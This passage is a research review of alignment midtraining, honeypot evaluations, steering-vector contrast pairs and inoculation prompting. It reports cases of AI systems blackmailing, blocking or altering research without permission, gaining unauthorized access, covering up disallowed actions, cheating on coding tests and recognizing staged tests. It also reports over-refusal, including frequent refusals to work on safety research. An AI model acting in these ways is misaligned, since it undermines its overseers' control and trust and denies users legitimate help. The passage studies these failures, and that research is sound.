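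A cleaner experiment would keep the decision fixed and change only the sentence after it. Suppose an AI that schedules deliveries could delete a rival program's logs to make itself look better, and every training reply begins "I'll leave the logs alone and finish the schedule." The next sentence could take one of these forms:

| Added content | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| A rule | My rules forbid me to delete logs that belong to others. |
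| A reason | The managers need accurate logs to decide which program works better. |
| Unrelated detail | The schedule covers nine trucks, and the first leaves at six. |

Each added sentence has eleven words. If the benefit comes only from having extra text, all three should improve behavior by about the same amount. If the model needs only a clear instruction, the rule should do as well as the reason. If reasons matter, the reason should do best, especially in situations that the rule doesn't mention.

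Outside researchers have compared rules with and without reasons. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little difference between them in a small open model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved AIs did little to improve results on realistic tests.

### What the honeypots can miss

Honeypots measure misconduct, so a model that declines every task gets a perfect score. They can't show whether the training also made Claude less useful. Askell and colleagues regard excessive caution as a real downside and write that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. In the sample conversation about the power grid, the user asks the assistant to recommend a threshold, and it says it shouldn't be the one to give a number. That may be wise for a power grid, but a model that learned the habit too broadly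 would frustrate people who ask ordinary questions.

Some evidence suggests that similar training can increase false refusals. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that refusals of harmless chat requests rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good traits such as truthfulness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to work on the research. The result doesn't show which part of Claude's training caused the refusals. Running XSTest or a similar test on the models from each of Kutasov and colleagues' ablations would show whether the final rewrite increases false refusals while reducing blackmail.

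A model can also improve on honeypots by learning what safety tests look like. In an experiment described in the same digest, researchers trained models on documents about how such tests are designed, with no examples from the tests and no descriptions of good behavior. Afterwards, one model, Nemotron 49B, took harmful actions in 3.2 percent of agentic misalignment tests, down from 56.3 percent. It also refused 12.3 percent of harmless requests, up from 4.5 percent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become more cautious in general or only behaved differently in situations that looked like tests.

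This concern applies most to the training sets that resemble the honeypots, since thousands of staged temptations could teach a model to recognize when a situation is staged. It applies less to the stories and the advice, where the model never faces the trap, although the advice prompts also contain tempting shortcuts. The better results on the broader assessment suggest that training on the advice did more than teach the model to spot these honeypots.

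Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and that the methods may work differently with another company's models and training. Later evidence supports their caution about coverage. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure and found scenarios in which newer Claude models blocked or altered research without permission, although the models told the team what they had done.

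Failures have also occurred outside simulations. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security testing, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a problem for this approach because a model that has learned to give reasons for good conduct can also give reasons for an exception.

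## Independent tests of training on explanatory documents

Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's models and mostly Anthropic's tests. Other teams have since tried similar documents on open models. They usually call the method *alignment midtraining*, because the documents come between a model's original training and its training as an assistant.

### One habit, two reasons

Demonstrations often fit more than one motive. An assistant that keeps recommending cream cheese might do so because the cheese is cheap or because it is American. Chloe Li and colleagues introduced *model spec midtraining* in 2026. In this method, a model trains on documents that discuss a specification of its behavior and link the behavior to a value, before it trains on demonstrations. If the method works, the same demonstrations should make one model favor affordable things and another favor American things, depending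 on the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents could steer later learning in this way, but three of the five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so their study is not really an independent test.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six open models. A model might favor America simply because it had trained on documents about America, whatever the demonstrations contained. They therefore measured how much more the documents changed a trait $T$ when demonstrations followed:

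$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

Of the twelve estimates (two values in six models), six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. The stated reason can therefore change what a model learns from the same demonstrations, but not reliably.

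The method did better against blackmail and similar misconduct. Baines and colleagues retested the models that Li's team had released and got these misalignment rates:

| Model | Ordinary assistant training | Demonstrations added | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

They then trained new versions of Qwen2.5 in which 2 percent of the demonstrations violated the specification. The misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents and from 44 to 65 percent without them. The rate stayed lower with the documents, but the bad examples raised it by a similar amount in both cases. With 20 percent bad examples, the model trained on the documents was back at 67 percent.

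Li and colleagues had reported much more resistance to bad examples. However, their curve for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50 percent misalignment with no bad examples, while another of their figures shows 5 percent for the same condition. The released model matches the 5 percent result. The method probably looked so robust because a curve that starts at 50 percent has little room to rise.

### Charter or coin

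For their main tests, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can follow one of two rules, the Charter or Coin. The Charter excludes crews that lack the skill or specialty for a voyage or have already done three that week. Among the rest, it favors the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further tie-breaks. The Charter never mentions price, whereas a clerk following Coin picks the cheapest crew.

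Baines and colleagues varied the documents widely by crossing 36 subject areas with 68 document types, from logbooks to oral histories. One model planned the titles and summaries without seeing either rule, so the Charter and Coin documents followed the same plan. Four models wrote the drafts, and each then criticized and rewrote its own. A judge rejected documents that misstated the rule or invented another reason for choosing a crew. Automatic filters removed near-duplicates and any text that copied twelve consecutive words of the rule. About four in five documents remained.

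After this training and some general assistant training, the models learned the task from 8,192 demonstrations. In the ambiguous demonstrations, the cheapest crew was also the correct one under the Charter. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model at 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter when the two rules later led to different crews.

| Earlier documents (190 million tokens) | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favor Coin | 2% favor the Charter |
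|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. But 164 examples favoring Coin undid nearly all of the Charter documents' effect. Increasing the Charter documents to a billion tokens raised the figure only from 13 percent to 17. Baines and colleagues say that the preference reversed in the other direction too, but the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew, 46 percent of the time versus 38.

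The documents are stronger than the 2 percent figure suggests. The other 98 percent of the demonstrations fit both rules, so every demonstration that distinguished between them favored Coin. A developer whose ordinary examples actively show the intended values would have more protection, although the Qwen2.5 results suggest that a few bad examples would still do harm.

The 164 examples also made almost no difference to what the models said in conversation. The two Charter models did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter and were about equally likely to put rules before profit when asked. Tests that rely on what a model says, such as Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of documents with chats, may therefore miss differences between models.

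### Descriptions and worked examples

About half of the Charter documents worked through a particular case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. In one ablation, Baines and colleagues replaced every worked case with general description, keeping the token count the same. After ambiguous demonstrations, Gemma-3-12B followed the Charter 65 percent of the time with the mixed documents, 37 percent with description alone and 22 percent with unrelated text. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the worked cases.

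The models also had trouble with two of the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew, which appeared in the documents but never affected a demonstrated choice. Even when all the demonstrations favored the Charter, GLM followed these two clauses only 53 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without the documents. For Gemma-3-27B, the figure rose from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described these clauses without working through them.

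These results are evidence against the idea that descriptions alone can teach a model behavior that nobody has demonstrated. They are weaker evidence about the value of giving reasons, because the Charter documents offer little justification. The instructions for writing them gave only one purpose, applying the Charter exactly. Some documents added a reason, such as making decisions easier to audit, but a constitution that argues for its values gives a model much more to generalize from.

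Changing the wording of the demonstrations themselves had no strong effect on Gemma-3-12B. Most replies were a single line naming the crew. Baines and colleagues tried ten reply formats for each kind of request, and in another run they added phrases such as "Registry precedence preserved" to present the choice as a Charter decision. These phrases name the rule without explaining it, however, so they are closer to labels than to the rationales in Kim and Kim's refusals.

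A second setting used an invented programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules. The documents covered all eight, but the later coding examples showed only four. GLM's use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent after 1,024 examples, and Gemma-4-12B's fell from 48 to 9 percent. The models still solved more problems, but usually with workarounds. Narrow demonstrations can thus weaken what varied documents taught, even if no demonstration contradicts it.

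Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning also weakened the Charter's influence. When a Gemma 4 model chose crews without reasoning first, the Charter documents put it only about 8 points ahead of the control. A version that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The models lost little of their other abilities. GLM's MMLU score barely changed, though it became slightly worse at following precise formatting instructions after training on the Charter or Coin documents. The midtrained models refused somewhat more of XSTest's safe requests than the original GLM, and their preferences became less consistent. Baines and colleagues measured these effects after task training on ambiguous demonstrations, so the documents may not have caused all of them. The study also used only one training run for most conditions.

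### More kinds of document, the same number of documents

None of these experiments varies only the diversity of the documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Believe It or Not*, where they taught models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them.

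More variety helped a great deal when the model had to reason from the fact, for example to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, but made little difference when they asked about the fact directly. At the lowest level of variety, the texts were paraphrases of a single description, so moving up from that level changed the format as well as the variety. But performance kept improving as they added more prompts, which supports the view that varied documents help a model use what it has learned.

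Variety also mattered more for some facts than others. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked about as well as 40,000 different documents for fairly plausible facts, but belief in one very implausible fact fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used only 2,000. Developers may therefore need far fewer different documents when a claim is already plausible to the model.

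Further ablations tested other features of the writing:

- Revising weak drafts to agree with one another and state the fact more directly helped substantially, while making them look more realistic mattered much less.
- Real institutions, invented ones and no institutions at all gave about the same results. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests.
- Documents worked better than plain explanations of the fact with the same total number of tokens.
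- Chats worked as well as documents if the model trained on the user's messages too. Training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice, worked less well.

The last result may partly explain why Kutasov and colleagues found an advantage for documents over chats. It probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the assistant's answers in their chats kept nearly all of the document.

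As a side effect, the training could make a model bring up what it had learned where it wasn't relevant. After learning a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced such intrusions by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text, and reduced them further by starting each document with a short tag that they left out of the loss. The model could then learn the fact while associating the habit of bringing it up with the tag.

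The documents also used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text did. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often made it reveal the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues think the repeated words caused this, though they did not retrain on documents without those words. They advise making sure that the model writing the documents doesn't call the fact surprising.

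### Documents that deny a claim

A document can also mention a claim to reject it. The sentence "It is a myth that the assistant hides its mistakes" contains the whole false claim, and the model has to learn that "myth" reverses the claim. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation neglect*, a 2026 paper by Harry Mayne and colleagues, as evidence that models can learn a fact imperfectly when documents contain negations. Baines and colleagues told the models writing their own corpus to state each rule positively and never to name the rival rule to deny it.

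In a related test, OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. Both sets included explanations of the AIs' choices. A third model received neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples scored highest and the one trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. But on five of seven conversational tests, the two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained without the documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. OpenAI suggests that the documents mainly made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. If so, a document's topic can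 matter more than which side it takes, at least on tests that differ from the training scenarios.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach concern for animals, a value that most alignment training ignores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote reports for 40 subject areas, presenting this concern as part of good practice. The reports varied in topic and institution but, by design, repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings". They contained no moral instructions, so the study tests repeated association more than ethical explanation.

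Llama 3.1 8B scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of concern for animals after training on documents, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The two sets had about the same number of examples, but the documents supplied 5.12 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the gap in scores doesn't show that the document format was responsible.

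Training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples removed most of the lead, leaving scores of 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000 examples, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report this loss but still list the lead's persistence through later training among their contributions.

A better control used documents about urban density that were made in the same way. Training on the animal documents led to a higher score on the animal test than training on the control documents (55.7 versus 44.8 percent). It also led to more compassion toward people, whom the animal documents never mentioned, and this effect remained after further instruction training. The researchers found no significant changes in power-seeking, acceptance of human control, resistance to jailbreaks or a test of common sense. They ran each safety test only once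 per model, so these checks would miss small effects.

Which model wrote the documents mattered almost as much as their subject. With the same templates, training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 percent for Grok-4-Fast's. But the same Gemini model also graded the answers, and it may have favored a style that the trained model had learned from Gemini's documents. Grading the answers with another model would test this.

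### Different results and different tests

Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that the effects of documents about AI behavior survived later instruction training, while in the animal study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw the effects of their documents drop sharply after such training. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. But in another of their experiments, which started from a base model, ordinary instruction training also greatly reduced compassion, so order can't be the whole explanation.

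Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This assessment carries some weight because it comes from Anthropic, which has strongly promoted such training, and the Charter experiments fit it well. However, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas they trained on. They rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios instead of training on documents, so both assessments could be right about their own methods.

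OpenAI's and Anthropic's results appear to conflict mostly because their tests and training differed. OpenAI trained on fictional scenarios and then taught its model to reason, whereas Kutasov and colleagues used discussions of a constitution, gave the model general chat training and measured blackmail. OpenAI's results on blackmail are in the same direction as Anthropic's. Blackmail was one of the two conversation tests on which the good and bad documents had clearly different effects, and the model trained on good behavior did better. On OpenAI's tests of AI agents, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average.

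## How the wording of contrast pairs shapes steering vectors

Alignment midtraining changes a model's weights by training it on millions of tokens of text, whereas a developer can compute a steering vector from a few dozen contrast pairs without changing the weights. The model isn't trained on these pairs, so it can't learn to repeat their stock phrases. But subtracting the model's activations on one side of the pairs from those on the other keeps every consistent difference between the two sides, including differences in length or tone that the developer never noticed.

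### What the subtraction keeps

Let $h(x)$ be the activations at one layer and one token position when the model reads text $x$. Each pair has a text $x^+$ that shows the behavior and a text $x^-$ that doesn't. The *difference of means* over $n$ pairs is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right]$$

To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations at that layer while the model writes.

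A simplified model might have only two activations, one that rises with honesty and one that rises with text length. A real model has thousands, and few of them track a single property so clearly. If the honest instruction about the client's delay gives (5, 7) and the dishonest one gives (3, 4), the difference is (2, 3). The table shows the differences for four such pairs.

| Pair | Honest text always longer | Honest text longer in pairs 1 and 3 only |
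|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (2, −4) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Average | (2, 3) | (2, −0.5) |

If the honest text is longer in every contrast pair, the steering vector affects length more than honesty, and adding many more pairs of the same kind would not change that. Most of the length difference cancels out if the honest text is longer in some pairs and shorter in others.

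More generally, each pair's difference is the sum of a behavior part $b$, an average style part $s$, and a remainder $e_i$ that varies at random around zero. The vector is then

$$v = b + s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the pairs are independent, the typical size of the last term falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, to about 14 percent of its single-pair size with 50 pairs and 6 percent with 250. Adding pairs doesn't shrink the style part $s$. A phrase that opens both texts of every pair mostly cancels, but one that opens only the honest texts stays in $s$.

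Re-pairing the honest and dishonest texts doesn't change the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The two groups therefore need to match only as a whole. Writing matched pairs is a convenient way to ensure this, since two texts about the same delay share a topic, which cancels within the pair.

### Seven ways to pose the same contrast

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven formats for the texts used to compute a steering vector. The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviors. Each question has one answer that matches the target behavior and one that doesn't.

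In the standard format, the two texts share a question but have different answers, and the researchers record the activations at the answer. The texts are almost perfectly matched in length and tone. But if the answer that matches the behavior were usually "Yes", the vector would include the difference between "Yes" and "No". Other formats add an instruction that encourages or discourages the behavior, five worked examples, or both. Some leave out the answer and record the activations at the end of the prompt.

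For every dataset and format, the researchers computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, which were always in the same plain format. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

All seven formats moved the average gap in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. But for about a third of the test questions, steering made the model favor the unwanted answer more than before. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets and depended more on the dataset than on the format.

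Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.86. Random sampling of questions can't explain these differences, because vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 questions in the same format had similarities above 0.99.

The arithmetic above suggests how such different vectors could work about equally well. Suppose two formats give the same behavior part, with length 1, and each adds a style part of length $r$ that is perpendicular to everything else. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is then

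$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

A similarity of 0.86 corresponds to a style part of length 0.4, and a similarity of 0.07 corresponds to one of length 3.6. In the second case, most of the vector would come from the format. This is only an illustration, because the formats also differ in where the researchers recorded the activations, and that alone could change the direction.

### A reliability check that a style difference can pass

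Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a follow-up master's thesis that appeared online in 2026, examined which geometric measures predict reliable steering. One is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Another is how well the vector separates the two groups of texts. To measure separation, Braun projects all the activations onto the line along $v$ and calculates

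$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on that line and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances.

Higher values of both measures predicted more reliable steering. For the behaviors hardest to steer, the pairs' differences pointed in scattered directions and the two groups overlapped. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to longer replies.

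A developer can compute both measures before steering anything, but neither can distinguish a behavior from a consistent difference in style. In the four-pair example, directional agreement is 0.99 when the honest text is always longer and 0.56 when the longer side varies. The vector that mostly encodes length gets the higher score, for the same reason that a shortcut scores well on data that resembles the training data. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the two texts in each pair already match in length, tone and stock phrases.

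### Many directions with the same score

The usual advice to match the pairs more closely assumes that there is one right direction to find. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior can't single out such a direction. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's logits is approximately

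$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how much each logit changes when each activation changes. Suppose some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v$$

and adding any multiple of $v_0$ gives a different vector with the same outputs. Infinitely many vectors would then fit the behavior equally well.

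The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also relies on the linear approximation, so it covers only small amounts of steering. Because the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, the two vectors are equivalent only if $v_0$ has no effect for any prompt. The proof implicitly treats the ineffective directions as one fixed set and doesn't show that different prompts share them.

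Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. In another test, which compared different kinds of prompt, the change reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

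They also computed a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

However, when Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits directly, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed them 54 to 105 percent as much as steering had. A vector that met the condition in the proof would have changed nothing. They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did, but a replacement also removes the original vector's effect. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, so if the model were equally sensitive to every direction, the added vector would change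 the logits about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The measured ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are ineffective is also weak. They counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions, and a model may respond strongly when its activations are shifted in a direction along which they rarely vary. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the remaining, unused directions and the ones in the proof.

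The experiments support a narrower claim, that a good score on one trait doesn't show which direction caused it. As Venkatesh and Kurapath say, they don't show that steering fails. They also don't show that the wording of the pairs is unimportant. Vectors that met the proof's condition would have the same side effects, because they would produce identical outputs. But two vectors that only tie on a formality classifier could differ in how often they make the model refuse, ramble or invent facts. Matching the pairs can remove known style differences from a vector, but only tests of other behaviors can show whether the resulting vector has fewer side effects.

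### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ran such tests on a large scale with two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed vectors for 67 behaviors, such as showing empathy or giving minimal answers, using about 50 pairs of prompts for each behavior. For each model, they kept the 47 to 52 vectors that reliably changed the behavior they were meant to change. They steered the models with these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts. Another model scored the replies for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

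Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested combinations showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behavior. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.90.

A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Vectors that increased initiative also tended to add examples and background explanation, while vectors that shortened answers did the reverse. Ong and colleagues checked whether this pattern appeared only because the judge gave long replies higher scores. Length could explain at most 19 percent of the variation, and the pattern remained after they removed the usual relationship between length and scores.

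These controls account for the length of the replies but not the length of the contrast prompts. If the prompts that express thoroughness are wordier than those that suppress it, the subtraction could add wordiness to the vector. The behaviors may also be inherently linked, since it is hard to give an example without writing more.

Ong and colleagues report three checks on whether the wording of their prompts caused the side effects. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Similar wording in the judge's scoring instructions explained only a few percent of the effects. Similarities between the judge's ratings of unsteered text did not predict the effects either. These results make noise and the scoring instructions unlikely causes, but the steering vectors all came from the same contrast pairs. A direct test of the wording would be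 to have other people rewrite the pairs and then recompute the vectors.

The side effects often depended on which behavior the researchers steered. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among combinations with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity can't predict such cases because it is the same in both directions. The best version of it explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects.

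Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast from unsteered text. It estimates how steering at one layer affects a later layer and compares the result with the activations typical of each behavior. Among the tenth of side effects it ranked largest, the forecast correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, so the forecast's advantage over it was small and not statistically significant. The judge's scores are only partly validated. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors without seeing the scores, and the researcher's and judge's rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's own standard for only four behaviors.

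### Style words that carry other styles with them

Some contrast pairs are made by adding an instruction such as "Please be professional", which may change more than the named style. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, measured this by prompting eight models with 13 common style words. They asked for replies of about the same length with and without the style instruction. A judge model then chose which of two replies was more professional, friendlier and so on.

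Asking a model for one style also changed other styles in its replies. Win rates on the styles an instruction didn't name differed from 50 percent, roughly the rate expected if it had no effect on them, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made replies seem less professional in six of the eight models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's friendly replies won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons on professionalism. In one model that Cho and colleagues examined closely, the friendly replies added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes. The replies were similar in length, so matching length alone would not remove these differences from a contrast pair.

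They also tried steering vectors as a remedy. To make friendly replies more professional, they subtracted activations under a neutral prompt from activations under "be professional" and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. Across 12 combinations of model and conversation type, this moved the style they wanted to correct 19.2 points in the desired direction but lowered the requested style by 21.9 points. Asking for both styles in the prompt improved the first by 28.5 points and reduced the second by 13.5, although those averages include two more models. A vector computed from a style instruction probably captures the same mix of habits that the instruction produces.

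### Recomputing a vector from paraphrases

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) use steering for unlearning and directly test rewording in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method, GUARD-IT, groups the forget texts by topic and averages the activations over every token in each group, so ordinary words count as much as facts. Ordinary words would supply 17 of the 20 activations in the average for the answer about Mara Quill.

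The method then removes whatever the forget average $p$ shares with the average $r$ of the retain texts:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

The model steers away from $v$ only when a question resembles one of the forget groups. A plain difference of means, $p - r$, suppressed the TOFU authors about as well as $v$ did, but on the two smaller Llama models the text began to lose fluency at a lower steering strength. Turani and colleagues attribute this to the plain difference keeping features that the forget and retain texts share.

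The rewording test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget two of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. Paraphrasing the test questions made no difference. Steering vectors computed from paraphrased forget texts instead of the originals still worked "but with less strength", whether or not the test questions were paraphrased.

This suggests that part of a vector's effect comes from the exact wording. The model had memorized the original sentences, so they probably activate that memory more strongly than paraphrases do. The test also favors the originals, because two of the forgetting score's four components measure how well the model reproduces the original answers.

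The result is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' gains from diverse wording, because gradient ascent changes the model's weights, while GUARD-IT only needs a direction that matches what the model has stored. Turani and colleagues replaced the originals with paraphrases, so we don't know whether a vector computed from both would work better than one from the originals alone.

Choosing when to steer affected collateral damage far more than this change of wording did. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every question, the one-billion-parameter model's utility score fell from 0.60 to zero. When they used a separate vector for each topic and steered only on relevant questions, the score stayed at 0.60.

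### Length, templates and the number of pairs

The number of pairs is the only one of these features with direct evidence. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 questions varied so much between samples that the variation hid differences between formats, whereas vectors from 200 to 500 questions were nearly the same every time. A stable vector can still be inaccurate, because 500 pairs with the same flaw will reliably give the same flawed vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath, and Ong and colleagues, each used about 50 pairs per vector, which falls between the two ranges.

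None of the studies reported here varied only the length of the contrast texts, and none isolated the effect of a shared template. Braun and colleagues came closest, but their formats changed the instructions, the examples and the position of the recorded activations in various combinations.

Researchers could test the effect of length directly with 250 pairs of honest and dishonest texts. They would write one version in which the texts in each pair are equally long, one with 20 harmless extra words in every honest text, and one with those words in a randomly chosen text from each pair. They would scale the three resulting vectors to have the same effect on honesty, then compare reply length, general ability and false refusals. If the arithmetic holds in real models, only the vector from the version with longer honest texts should noticeably change reply length relative to the equal-length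 version. Researchers could test templates the same way by replacing the extra words with a stock opening in one text of each pair, both or neither.

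## Whether meaning or surface form decides what is learned

Subtracting activations treats differences in meaning and wording alike, and how far training does the same is an open question. Kim and Kim's models refused more harmless requests when their safety training replies opened with a polite phrase unrelated to safety, which suggests that form matters. Meaning also seems to matter, since the models refused fewer harmless requests when the explanations named the harmful act. But both changes altered the text that the models learned to write. Inoculation prompts allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change one instruction and keep every training reply the same.

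### Teaching capitals without Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also uses Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. To teach only the capitals, Tan and colleagues kept the answers the same but put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, and removed it for the test. GPT-4.1 then answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

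The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It answered in capitalized English 75 percent of the time after inoculation against Spanish, and in ordinary Spanish 96 percent of the time after inoculation against capitals. The system prompt in these tests ended in "Be concise." Without those two words, the first figure was 35 percent.

The training loss may explain why this works. Training pushes the model toward each correct token in proportion to one minus that token's probability, so when an instruction already makes a habit likely, there is little left to learn. Suppose the model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.95 when told to speak Spanish. The instruction then cuts the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push toward capitals stays strong because the instruction barely makes them more likely.

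In 2025, Anthropic published *Inoculation prompting*, which describes a similar method where training prompts request bad behavior such as cheating on coding tests. The original theory was that the prompt made cheating a case of following instructions. In the online discussion of the work, a project member instead said the method worked because the prompt made the model behave worse than the training data, so training would not strengthen the bad behavior.

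### Which instructions work

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or hateful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent it in GPT-4.1 with four different system prompts:

| Prompt | Content | Prevented most emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| General | The assistant is malicious and evil. | Yes |
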